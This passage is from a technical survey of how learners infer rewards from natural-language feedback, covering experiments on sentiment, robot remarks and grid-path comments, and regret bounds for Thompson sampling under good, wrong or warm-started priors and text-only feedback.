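and the standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7. One sentence has almost settled the question. The estimate is higher than any object's true value because sentiment scores aren't points, but this does little harm, since the robot only needs to know which objects are worth more than others. A more serious problem is that the learner treats enthusiasm as a precise measurement. A teacher who writes "amazing" and one who writes "good" might mean the same thing.

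Praise is harder to use. Suppose the robot collects two blue squares and two pink ones, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent" (+17). With no earlier comments, the regression puts both kinds at about 16.3, with a standard deviation of 3.6, because the comment doesn't identify which kind prompted the praise. If the regression already includes the comment about blue squares, its estimate for blue rises only slightly, to 13.1, and its estimate for pink is 19.3. The learner then chooses what to collect in the next round by Thompson sampling, with comments in place of rewards.

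The second program, the pragmatic one, adds two hand-written rules. Teachers often wrote just "pink circles", which VADER scores as neutral, so the literal program would give pink circles a value of zero. The pragmatic program counts a bare mention as approval (+15). It also lowers its estimate for everything a teacher left out, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters. These rules are much cruder than the pragmatic forager's reasoning about why a guide chose one sentence over another. The third program is a small neural network trained on the human pairs to predict the weights directly from a comment and a list of what the robot had collected.

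The researchers paired the three programs with 148 new people. The scores below are percentages of the best possible score, averaged over all ten rounds, so early mistakes count.

| Learner | With comments replayed from the human pairs | With live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic program missed about 57% of the available reward, human learners 56%, and the other two programs about 65%. Human learners had an unfair advantage because they saw their score after each round and the programs didn't, but some of them ignored their teachers. The neural network could not handle negative descriptions properly, probably because teachers rarely wrote them.

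In a further test, the pragmatic program received only one type of comment at a time and scored 58.2 from descriptions, 50.4 from verdicts and 31.7 from suggestions. This fits the finding that descriptions helped tourists more than instructions did when they had several patches to visit. No learner received scores without comments, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the comments reduced regret.

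### What a request says about preferences

People usually talk to an assistant to get something done, and any teaching is a side effect. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a flight-booking game. A customer had secret preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and asked an assistant for the best of three flights. In each later round, the assistant saw three new flights and could either guess the best one (25 points if right, −100 if wrong) or ask for another request (−20 points). Customers wrote 2,568 requests over 813 games.

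The difficulty is that "the JetBlue flight" might express a liking for JetBlue or might just be the easiest way to point at one of the three. Lin and colleagues model the speaker as doing a bit of both:

$$P(u \mid w) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid w) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid w).$$

The first term is the probability of the words $u$ if a customer with preferences $w$ only wants to identify today's best flight. The second is the probability of the same words if the customer is describing those preferences. The weight $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.5, has a similar role to the horizon in the mushroom study. Neural networks trained on other games supply the two probabilities, and Bayes' rule turns them into beliefs about $w$.

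In an invented example, a customer choosing among three flights says "the JetBlue one", which is also the most expensive. The assistant initially thinks it equally likely that the customer loves JetBlue or loves expensive flights. Either kind of customer would want this flight, and would say "the JetBlue one" half the time if merely pointing it out. If describing their tastes, the JetBlue lover would say it 90% of the time and the lover of expensive flights 10%. An assistant that considers only the chosen flight stays 50% confident that the customer loves JetBlue, while one that considers only the description becomes 90% confident. Weighting the two interpretations equally gives the comment a probability of 0.7 from a JetBlue lover and 0.3 from a lover of expensive flights, so the assistant ends up 70% confident.

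On new sets of three flights, the mixture picked the customer's true favourite 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% using only the choice of flight, 57.8% using only the description, and 33% by chance. A program given three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the others would get 60.2%. These figures come from the 91 games in which the human players scored highest, so accuracy would probably be lower for an average customer.

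At 59% accuracy, guessing every time loses about 26 points a round, while asking loses 20, so to play well an assistant would have to guess only when it was confident. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy and the distance between the estimated and true preferences, neither of which is regret. Accuracy, for instance, gives no more credit for choosing the second-best flight than for choosing the worst.

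The wording of customers' requests helped most when the assistant had seen only a few requests. The advantage over using flight choices alone generally shrank with more requests because customers kept mentioning the same one or two favourite features, whereas each new choice gave some evidence about all eight.

### One remark against one choice

The usual way to teach a robot what somebody wants is to show them two clips of its movements and ask which is better. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, compared this with showing one clip and asking for a remark such as "move further from the pan". (A clip shows one trajectory, the robot's sequence of positions and movements.) Their method works in four steps:

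1. Before any user arrives, train a network on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. The network gives every trajectory a list of numbers $\phi$ and every sentence a list $\psi$, and learns to make $\psi$ point from the first trajectory towards the second.
2. When a user comments on a clip, add the two lists. The sum $\phi + \psi$ represents an imaginary trajectory that is like the clip but further from the pan.
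3. Train the reward model to score the imaginary trajectory above the real one, using the standard formula for choices, $P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)})$.
4. Train it also to score that imaginary trajectory above others made by adding remarks the user could have made but didn't.

The fourth step is the main reason a remark can carry more information than a choice. Suppose the robot moves more slowly in one clip than in another and also stays further from the pan. A user who picks the slower clip might care about safety or might just dislike fast robots. Saying "move further from the pan" rules out the second explanation and suggests that distance matters more to the user than anything else they might have mentioned.

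Information theory limits how much information a choice or a remark can carry. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a user might sensibly make any one of four remarks (faster, slower, further from the pan, get a better grip on the spoon), and all are equally likely, the remark carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If nearly everybody would make the same remark whatever they wanted, it carries almost no information.

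Knowing the reason for a choice matters most when conditions change. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that always sees a large red box beside a small blue one. The user always prefers the large box, but the robot could infer that the user prefers red, and would then reach for the small box when the colours are swapped. If the user adds "because it picks up the large box", the robot can attribute the choice to size. In simulated tasks, adding reasons made the inferred rewards up to 1.5 times as accurate after such a change. Hwang and colleagues measured this accuracy and later success at the tasks, but not regret.

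Yang and colleagues compared remarks with choices using ten people and a real robot arm, which had to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks and made 20 choices, and after every five they rated the trajectory that the learned reward function ranked best. In surveys afterwards, they scored the remark method 23.9% higher on average. Giving a remark, including typing it, took 11.3% less time than making a choice, presumably because users had only one clip to watch. Nine of the ten people called remarks time-efficient and one said the same of choices, but more people found choices convenient (eight) than remarks (six).

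The study could not measure regret because nobody knew these users' true reward functions. The ratings are also noisy, and for the remark method they fell between the fifth and tenth query. In simulations, where Yang and colleagues knew the true rewards, the robot learned faster from remarks than from choices. But the simulated users commented only on features that the training sentences covered.

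### Vague words and missing features

Even within that limited vocabulary, the network matched the direction of a new sentence to a new pair of trajectories only 83% to 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, a comment such as "move closer" would push the reward model the wrong way. Yang and colleagues also note that the robot can use only remarks about objects in its training data. If the training sentences never mention a glass, a user who is worried about one cannot tell the robot, although choosing between two clips might still show that something was wrong with the rejected one.

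One remedy is to let comments change the list of features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections that prompted a robot arm to revise how it represented its task, and the robot learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. The methods it was compared with got worse over time as their lists filled with features irrelevant to what the person wanted. Adding a feature for every comment can therefore make learning worse.

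Some preferences are hard to put into words. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) studies how to make a four-legged robot walk in a "happy" or "scared" way. Five numbers define a walk, including speed, body tilt and the order in which the feet land, and few people could say what those numbers should be for "happy". When GPT-4 chose them from the description alone, the average squared error was 0.821. Learning from simulated rankings of random walks gave 0.455, and learning from simulated rankings of walks that GPT-4 had proposed gave 0.223. With only four random walks to rank, though, learning from rankings often did worse than GPT-4 using only the description.

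In a small live test, five people could also keep commenting after they saw the robot walk. This raised their average rating from 3.9 to only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the combined method. A newer language model might translate the comments better, but the comments would still leave out whatever the person couldn't describe.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) have people compare two clips by naming their own criteria and choosing a winner on each. This helps when neither clip is obviously better, such as when one robot serves toast with its fingers and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. From 295 pairs of clips, the researchers got more than 1,477 judgements on 41 criteria. Each judgement took about half as long as a single overall choice, although five per pair take longer in total. On real robots, the method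 beat the next best by 38 percentage points. In a simulated sorting task, its lead was within the margin of error (84% success against 79%) when the other method had as many comparisons to learn from. Torne and colleagues measured task performance and labelling time, not regret.

### Labels for individual squares

A learner that gives a whole attempt one score loses most of the information in a comment like "The start is good, but the end is bad." *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) uses a language model to work out which parts of an attempt a comment refers to.

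Their main task is a grid of 5 by 10 squares with a hidden target path. The agent makes ten moves, each up or to the right, and earns a point for every step on the path. A person who can see the path comments on the attempt. GPT-4o receives the comment, the squares visited and the positions of landmarks such as a clock or a sofa. It classifies the comment and returns a list of squares labeled 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The agent starts by giving each square a 50% chance of being on the path, and the first label moves that to 75% or 25%. So "go above the clock" can raise the estimate for the square above the clock to 75%, even if the agent has never been there. The agent then takes the path with the highest expected score.

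Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 26 people and ran about 50 trials for each type of feedback, with four rounds of feedback per trial. They report the value gap, the difference in reward between the best path and the one the agent would take. Adding up the gaps over successive attempts gives the regret, so this study comes closest of these to measuring it.

At first the comments were no better than simple choices between two paths (p = 0.55). Some people wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the agent couldn't see the path or the star. Others compared the attempt with an earlier one that the language model had no record of. For a new set of trials, the researchers gave people half a page of writing tips, which told them to say which steps or places were good and not to mention the path or compare attempts. With the tips, a single comment cut the value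 gap by 42%, and four comments cut it to about a third, significantly better than choices. The agent found the exact path in 25.5% of trials, compared with none for choices or for comments without tips.

An agent that received the true reward for every square it visited found the exact path about as often (25.0%) but did worse after one round. Rewards gave it no information about squares it hadn't visited, whereas a person can say where to go. By the fourth round, the agent with true rewards had the smaller average gap, but the difference was not statistically significant.

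Wrong attribution remained common even with the tips. Only 70.6% of the labels from comments were correct, against 63.7% for choices, where the method labels every square on which the two paths differ. If good and bad squares are equally common, a label that is right 70.6% of the time carries only about 0.13 bits. Comments are still useful because one comment can produce many labels. Checking the labels against other models would help, since labels that five models agreed on were right 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one model produced.

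Stronger models also interpreted the comments better, but they couldn't replace the tips, because no model can recover a path's position if the input doesn't include it. The best of the seven models tested found the exact path in 8.8% of trials without tips, while even GPT-3.5 found it in 9.8% with them.

The study also compared comments with a sentiment method, which it credits to the collecting-game experiment, and found that comments worked far better. This wasn't a fair test of the earlier method, because the instructions for the sentiment condition asked only for an overall verdict, such as "it is horrible", which gave a regression no features to use.

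Two further tests, with a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube, are weaker evidence because one of the researchers wrote all the comments. On the cube, ten comments produced an orange X on the front face, while ten choices between two clips achieved almost nothing. But each of the first nine comments included some version of "the goal is to have an orange X", which a choice can't convey. In a second cube task, where the pattern was the Italian flag, learning from five comments levelled off at a reward of 6.67 out of a possible 7.88. The researchers suspect that the result already looked good enough to the person commenting.

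## Proofs about advice used as a starting belief

A learner can turn advice into a prior, a set of starting probabilities, and then learn from real rewards. Bandit theory bounds how much the advice can reduce regret, and how much it can increase regret if it is wrong. The theorems cover priors from any source and are not specific to language, so applying them to verbal advice is an inference that depends on first converting the words into probabilities.

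*LLM-Prior* (2025) gives a simple example of that step. A language model reads a description of what someone believes about a coin and returns a Beta distribution over the coin's chance of landing heads. Starting from Beta(a, b) is equivalent to having already seen a − 1 heads and b − 1 tails. For a person with no information, the model returned Beta(1, 1), which is equivalent to no tosses. For a person who was "very certain" that the coin mostly lands heads, it returned Beta(18, 2), which is equivalent to 17 heads and one tail. If the coin is actually fair, it takes about 60 tosses to bring the learner's average estimate down from 0.9 to 0.6. The conversion therefore determines both the learner's initial estimate and how much evidence it takes to change it.

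### Fewer bits left to learn

The best-known result on the benefit of a good prior is in Russo and Van Roy's *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014). The result depends on the entropy $H$ of the best action, which measures how unsure the learner is about which action is best. With $N$ equally likely candidates, the entropy is $\log_2 N$ bits, so it is 10 bits for 1,024 candidates and 6 bits for 64.

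The proof compares what each step costs with what it teaches, using a quantity called the information ratio:

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{(\text{expected regret in step } t)^2}{\text{information gained in step } t \text{ about the best action}}.$$

1. Write $I_t$ for the information gained. By definition, the expected regret in step $t$ is $\sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t}$.
2. Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number $\bar\Gamma$. For a fixed total of information, the sum of the square roots is largest when every step teaches the same amount, so total regret is at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, T \sum_t I_t}$.
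3. The learner can't gain more information about the best action than it lacked at the start, so $\sum_t I_t \le H$.

Expected regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma H T}$. Good advice lowers $H$, so the learner has less to find out by trial and error.

Russo and Van Roy show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling keeps the ratio below $d/2$ when average rewards are a weighted sum of $d$ features. When one action's reward gives no information about the others, the limit is half the number of actions. Their proof does not cover contextual bandits, but other researchers later extended the method to them.

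Suppose a learner will take 1,000 steps and has 1,024 actions with ten features, all equally likely to be best. The entropy is 10 bits, or 6.93 in the natural logarithms the formula uses, so the bound is $\sqrt{10 \times 6.93 \times 1000/2}$, or 186. If an adviser narrows the field to 64 actions that still vary in all ten features, the entropy falls to 6 bits and the bound to 144, a drop of about 23%, since $\sqrt{6/10}$ is 0.775. The advised learner needs only 60% as many steps to reach the same bound on average regret.

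The drop is much larger if the actions share no features. Thompson sampling never picks an action to which it assigns zero probability of being best, so the number of actions in the bound also falls from 1,024 to 64, and the whole bound falls by 81%. This holds only if the learner rules out the other 960 actions completely. If it gives each of them a tiny probability of being best, the number stays at 1,024 and the bound falls by roughly 23%.

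These are upper bounds on regret, so a smaller bound does not guarantee smaller regret. Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) proves one, and its examples of outside information include human advice and text from language models. This lower bound also grows with $\sqrt{HT}$ and is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log K}$ of the upper bound, where $K$ is the number of actions. For 1,024 actions that factor is about 3.2, before counting the unknown constants, so the two bounds together support the general trend but can't confirm a saving as small as 23%.

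Real advice seldom rules options out so neatly. In *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026) treat advice as a recommendation that is sometimes wrong, and subtract the information it carries from the entropy $H$. In their example, a simulated chemotherapy trial with eight dose levels, $H$ is 2.08 in natural units and a recommendation from a model of the body can carry at most 0.77, which leaves 1.31. A learner without the recommendation would need up to 1.59 times as many treatment cycles to do as well. In their simulation the prior cut regret by a factor of 1.85, more than the 1.26 (the square root of 1.59) that the formula suggests, so the formula is only a loose guide to any particular case. They also point out that an adviser's general accuracy is the wrong measure, because an adviser who overrates every option by the same amount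 still recommends the best one, while one whose estimates are nearly perfect may put the top two in the wrong order.

### Why the saving fades

A forager who keeps tasting mushrooms will eventually know the feature values, and after that the advice adds nothing. For a fixed task like this, the factor $\sqrt{H}$ is misleading if taken at face value, because it implies that advice saves the same percentage however long the learner continues. The lower bound comes from tasks in which the differences between actions shrink as the run gets longer, so the learner never quite finishes learning.

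Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, separate the two parts of the cost. They study Thompson sampling where rewards are linear in the features and both the prior and the noise follow a bell curve. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is at most

$$\sigma d\sqrt{T} + d\,r\sqrt{V},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ the number of features, $r$ the greatest length of an action's feature list and $V$ the total variance of the prior. Only the second term depends on the prior, and it doesn't grow with $T$. Zhu and colleagues call it burn-in, the price of reducing the initial uncertainty to the level of the noise, and give a lower bound which indicates that no algorithm can avoid it. Earlier bounds of this kind multiplied the two terms together.

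The mushroom task provides plausible values. It has six features, and each mushroom has two of them, so $d = 6$ and $r = \sqrt 2$. The forager's original prior gives $V = 12$. We assume that the noise is 1 and that advice halves the spread of the prior.

| Steps | Bound without advice | Bound with advice | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 59 | 45 | 25% |
| 250 | 124 | 110 | 12% |
| 2,500 | 329 | 315 | 4% |

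The advice lowers the bound by about 15 points in every row, but those points are a shrinking share of the total. The human guides' advice reduced the mushroom foragers' regret by about a fifth over only 25 patches. By this reasoning, the percentage would have been lower in a longer experiment.

### A confident mistake

All of these bounds average over the learner's own prior, which amounts to assuming that the prior is right. If a learner is certain that the wrong action is best, its prior has zero entropy and its expected regret under that prior is zero, even though it loses reward at every step.

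Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, instead study regret in the learner's actual environment. They consider two actions and two candidate reward models, and write $p$ for the prior probability of the true model. The worst-case regret of Thompson sampling grows as $\sqrt{T/p}$ when the prior is poor and as $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when it is good. They prove matching lower bounds for both cases.

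The upper bounds hold only if no single reward is more than $s$ times as likely under one model as under the other. The formula for good priors also requires $p$ to be at least $1 - 1/(8s^2)$. For example, if one model gives an action a 60% chance of success and the other gives it 40%, $s$ is 1.5 and $p$ must be at least about 94%. Here are the formulas for a run of 10,000 steps.

| Prior probability of the truth | Formula | Value without constants |
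|---|---|---|
| 99% | $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ | 10 |
| 50% | $\sqrt{T/p}$ | 141 |
| 10% | $\sqrt{T/p}$ | 316 |
| 1% | $\sqrt{T/p}$ | 1,000 |

Misleading advice that lowers the learner's belief in the truth from 50% to 1% raises the bound about sevenfold. The constants are large and differ between the two formulas, so the first row can be compared only roughly with the others. With that caveat, going from 50% to 99% confidence in the advice lowers the bound by 131 if the advice is right and raises it by 859 if it is wrong. The adviser must therefore be right about 87% of the time for the learner to break even. Following the advice is well worthwhile if the adviser is right 99% of the time, as the learner believes.

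In Liu and Li's hard case for a poor prior, the loss arises because the learner rarely tries the only action that could correct its belief. Action B succeeds half the time under both models, so it provides no evidence about which is true. Action A succeeds 53.5% of the time under the true model and 46.5% under the false one (for $p$ = 1% and 10,000 steps). The learner starts with a 1% belief that A is best, so Thompson sampling at first tries A about once in a hundred steps. At that rate it would try A about 100 times in the whole run, but it needs roughly 460 tries to raise that belief from 1% to 50%. It tries A more often as its belief recovers, though the increase is slow at first.

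The formula $\sqrt{T/p}$ would greatly overstate regret for a task like mushroom foraging. Five possible values for each of six features give 15,625 reward functions, so a forager who starts without strong beliefs gives the true one a tiny probability. The forager still does well because each tasting is evidence against many wrong functions at once. Liu and Li's models don't share structure in this way, and they leave open how sensitive Thompson sampling is when models do. Structured models can also cause trouble, since small errors may build up. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) constructs pairs of priors for which the difference in Thompson sampling's behaviour over $n$ steps is at least $n/2$ times the difference between the priors.

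A cleverer algorithm would not entirely avoid the regret caused by a wrong prior. In the dosing example, Shufaro and colleagues suppose that the prior puts 80% on the wrong dose and that the right one is better by 0.2. They prove that, in at least one such problem, any learner that favours the dose it rates most likely to be right must give about 30 inferior doses before it is 99% sure of the right one. The same formula gives about 20 for an even prior over the eight doses, so the mistaken confidence adds about 10. This minimum grows only with the logarithm of the confidence, and a prior of 99% on the wrong dose raises it to about 40.

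In some cases the learner never recovers. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes safe actions that succeed half the time and risky ones that may succeed three quarters of the time. The learner's prior gives each risky action only a $1/T^2$ chance of being that good, or one in a million for a run of 1,000 steps. The learner will almost certainly never try a risky action, and if one is good, it loses a quarter of a point per step on average. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds a related problem when none of the learner's candidate models is true. In the "self-confirming" case, Thompson sampling settles permanently on one of two actions by chance, and it can be the worse one.

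### A warm start that goes wrong

Advice can also be a set of earlier judgements. For instance, a news site might ask its editors to rate articles and then learn from what visitors read. Starting from such data is called a warm start. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly a warm start can go if editors and readers disagree slightly.

The counterexample has two options, A and B. B is worse than A by $\Delta/2$ in the old data but is actually better by $\Delta/2$. The learner uses UCB and counts the old examples as if it had collected them itself. With $n$ old examples of each option, it gives B a bonus of $2\sqrt{\ln t/n}$ in round $t$. It won't try B until this bonus at least makes up for B's apparent deficit of $\Delta/2$, which can't happen before round $e^{\Delta^2 n/16}$. If $n$ is of the order of $1/\Delta^3$, the wait is of the order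 of $e^{1/\Delta}$ rounds and the total loss is of the order of $\Delta e^{1/\Delta}$. A learner that ignored the old data would lose only about $1/\Delta$, up to logarithmic factors.

For $\Delta = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, that is about 2,200 compared with 10. The damage depends heavily on how many old examples the learner accepts at the start, even when the data are equally wrong. Working through the algorithm for this $\Delta$ shows that a learner starting with 160 examples first tries B after 64 rounds, when it has lost about 3 points. With 1,600 examples, it first tries B after about 2,300 rounds and has lost about 115 points. With 16,000, it takes nearly 800,000 rounds and loses about 39,000 points.

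This matters for language because somebody has to decide how many observations a sentence is worth. In the earlier example, "very certain" counted as 18 imaginary coin tosses, which a learner can overcome fairly soon if the advice is wrong. A system that treated an expert's remark as thousands of observations could follow wrong advice for an impractically long time.

### Letting rewards set the weight

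Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to let the rewards decide how much the old data should count:

1. In a small share of rounds, pick an action at random, so that evidence about every action keeps arriving.
2. Choose several weightings, from "old data only" to "new rewards only", and train a separate policy for each on the mixture.
3. Score each weighting by how well its policies would have done in the rounds so far. The learner sees only the reward of the action it took, so it counts a result more heavily when it had been unlikely to pick that action.
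4. Act on the weighting with the best score, and repeat.

Each policy is scored on each round before it trains on that round's reward, so a weighting can't score well by memorizing results. Zhang and colleagues prove that regret is never much higher than that of the same learner without old data, apart from a small increase from comparing the weightings.

They tested this on 524 classification datasets, hiding the labels of all but the chosen action and corrupting the old data to various degrees. With eight weightings, the method was the best or close to it in every condition. When a quarter of the old labels were wrong, it beat both ignoring them and relying on them alone. Ignoring the old labels was slightly better when all of them were wrong, and trusting them without exploration was better when all were right. As theory predicts, the old labels alone did well when there were only about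 three new rounds per old example, and learning from scratch did well when there were 184. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar weighting to a language model's predictions.

The random choices in step 1 that provide this protection reduce reward even when the advice is perfect. With the usual amount of exploration, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee allows regret to grow as $T^{2/3}$, much faster than UCB's on a fixed task. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. Even with unlimited old data, no method can do substantially better than UCB when the data are right and also match UCB whenever they are misleading, unless it has outside knowledge of how wrong the data might be. A forager who reduces regret by believing that blue mushrooms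 are bad does so by rarely eating them, so she has too few tastings to notice if the advice is wrong.

The method that works best in practice depends on how accurate the starting belief is. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 200-step simulations that began from biased data. With 20 or 50 earlier examples, the bias was strong, and a method that weighs each action's regret against the information it would provide did better than Thompson sampling. With 100 examples, the starting belief was already accurate, and plain UCB did best.

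Cheung and Lyu's method, MIN-UCB, needs a limit on how far each action's old average reward could be from its true average. It calculates two optimistic scores for each action and uses the lower. One score uses only new rewards, and the other pools them with the old data and adds an allowance for the possible error. If the limit is tight and the old data are plentiful, the pooled score is lower and the learner benefits from the old data. With a loose limit, the learner ends up ignoring the old data. A single limit per action cannot show that an adviser is reliable about colours but unreliable about markings. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) tries to learn in which directions the old data are biased. A human adviser could state the limit along with the advice, as in "green is worth about 2, give or take 1", but MIN-UCB's guarantee would then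 depend on that limit being right.

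## Proofs about learning from text when rewards are hidden

In the theorems above, a learner with a wrong starting belief could correct it because every action brought a reward. When rewards are hidden, text is the learner's only evidence. Xu and colleagues (2025; ICML 2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can still keep regret low from text alone. They also define a measure for comparing kinds of feedback, such as "wrong" and "wrong, and here is where".

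### Hypotheses and the verifier

At each step the learner takes an action $a$ and reads a message $o$. The hidden reward is between 0 and 1.

A hypothesis $\eta$ is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward of every action and the messages that action would produce. For a film recommender, it might describe a user who likes recent fantasy films. One hypothesis, $\eta^*$, is true, and the learner has two tools for finding out what it needs to know about $\eta^*$.

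The reward mapping turns any hypothesis into a reward function $r_\eta$. The learner knows this mapping but not which hypothesis to apply it to. In the film example, a language model could serve as the mapping by judging whether a film suits the person described.

The hypothesis verifier compares a hypothesis with a message and returns a loss $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the two are consistent and higher if they conflict. Xu and colleagues liken it to a unit test, since a hypothesis that passes may still be false. The learner doesn't have to predict what people will say, which would be much harder than checking whether a message fits a hypothesis.

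In their example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner calls heads or tails and hears "match" or "miss". For each hypothesis about the coin, the verifier returns a loss of 1 if the message would be impossible under that hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. If the learner calls heads and hears "match", the probability of heads can't be 0, so that hypothesis gets a loss of 1 and the other two get 0. A fuller message might add that the coin seems to favour tails. A verifier that could use this remark would also penalize the hypothesis of a fair coin.

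Feedback is unbiased if the true hypothesis has the lowest average loss, or ties for it, on the messages it generates:

$$\eta \in \arg\min_{\eta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{O \sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a, O, \eta')\big] \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $f_\eta(a)$ is the distribution of messages after action $a$ if $\eta$ is true. Some messages can be misleading, and the verifier can misread some, as long as the errors don't favour a false hypothesis on average. The coin game meets this condition because the true hypothesis never gets any loss.

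### The transfer eluder dimension

Suppose the learner has tried several actions and read the feedback messages. If two hypotheses fit all the messages but assign different rewards to another action, that action is independent of the earlier ones. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of all those before it. When this dimension is small, a few messages are enough to determine the rewards. It is infinite when the messages are random text.

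For the formal version, choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ and write $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a)$ for the lowest average loss that any hypothesis can have on action $a$ when $\eta'$ is true. An action $a$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if every pair of hypotheses $\eta, \eta'$ with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2$$

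also has $|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon$. Otherwise it is $\epsilon$-independent. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions for which, at some tolerance $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, each is independent of its predecessors.

The "transfer" in "transfer eluder dimension" is from evidence in text to conclusions about reward. The older eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, has the same form but uses rewards for both the evidence and the conclusions.

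### A hidden solution with five steps

Xu and colleagues apply the measure to a learner searching for a hidden chain of reasoning. Suppose the solution has five steps with ten options for each, like a five-digit code. An attempt earns 1 if all five steps are right and 0 otherwise, so regret is the number of wrong attempts. The table gives the order of the dimension for four kinds of feedback, with $S$ options per step and $L$ steps. The last column directly counts how many wrong attempts a careful learner could make.

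| Feedback | Order of the dimension | With 10 options and 5 steps | Most wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | $S^L$ | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Position of the first error | $SL$ | 50 | 45 |
| Correction of the first error | $L$ | 5 | 5 |
| Full demonstration | constant | 1 | 1 |

With pass-or-fail feedback, each failure rules out one of the 100,000 codes. If the message is "the third step is the first mistake", the learner knows that the first two steps are right and that the option it tried for the third is wrong. It keeps the first two and tries another option for the third, so it makes at most nine errors at each position. If the message also gives the correct third step, the learner makes at most one error at each position. A sixth step would multiply the pass-or-fail figure by ten, but would add only ten to the figure for locating errors and one to the figure for correcting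 them.

Feedback can help this much without including the answer. In a second example, the learner searches for a hidden binary string of length $L$ and is told which positions it got right. The dimension is 1 because a single attempt reveals the whole string, whereas learning from pass or fail takes time of order $2^L$.

The proofs of the figures 50 and 5 hold one true solution fixed, but the formal definition allows each action in the sequence to have its own pair of hypotheses. Read literally, the definition gives a dimension of at least 10,000 for both locating and correcting the first error. The 10,000 codes that end in 0 form a sequence that shows this. Each code is paired with two hypotheses, one in which it is the solution and one in which the solution differs from it only in the last digit. Every earlier code in the sequence has its first error before the last digit, so it gets the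 same message under both hypotheses, yet the two disagree about the current code. The regret proof compares hypotheses only with the true one, so the smaller figures are enough for it. The direct count in the last column doesn't depend on the definition.

A demonstration tells the learner all it needs here because the problem is the same each time. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), by contrast, every round brings a new question, and the learner sees an answer but no reward. The regret bound is of order $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal R|}$ when demonstrators may be imperfect, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions.

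### Feedback that discriminates between rewards

Could text be harder to learn from than plain rewards? By this measure it can't, if the feedback is discriminative. This means that whenever two hypotheses disagree about an action's reward, the verifier penalizes the false one at least in proportion to the squared difference:

$$|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|^2 \le C_F\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a,o,\eta')-\ell^{\min}_\eta(a)\big],$$

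for some constant $C_F$. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Take a longest sequence of actions in which each is independent of its predecessors when the evidence is text.
2. For each action there is then a pair of hypotheses that fit the earlier messages about equally well but disagree about this action's reward.
3. Because the feedback is discriminative, two hypotheses that fit the earlier messages about equally well must also predict similar rewards for the earlier actions.
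4. Seeing those earlier rewards would therefore not have separated the pair either, so the action is also independent when the evidence is rewards.

The transfer eluder dimension is therefore at most the eluder dimension for rewards, once the loss is multiplied by $C_F$. Intuitively, a learner that can recover the reward from a message can ignore the rest of the message, so the extra information can make learning easier but not harder.

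Whether feedback is discriminative depends on the verifier as well as the words. In the coin game, the simple verifier cannot distinguish a probability of 0.1 from one of 0.5, because neither makes any message impossible. A better verifier would score a match as 1 and a miss as 0, and define the loss as the squared difference between that score and the hypothesis's predicted chance of a match. If the coin is fair and the learner calls heads, the true hypothesis has an average loss of 0.25 and the hypothesis of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.41. The gap of 0.16 equals the squared difference in expected reward, $0.4^2$.

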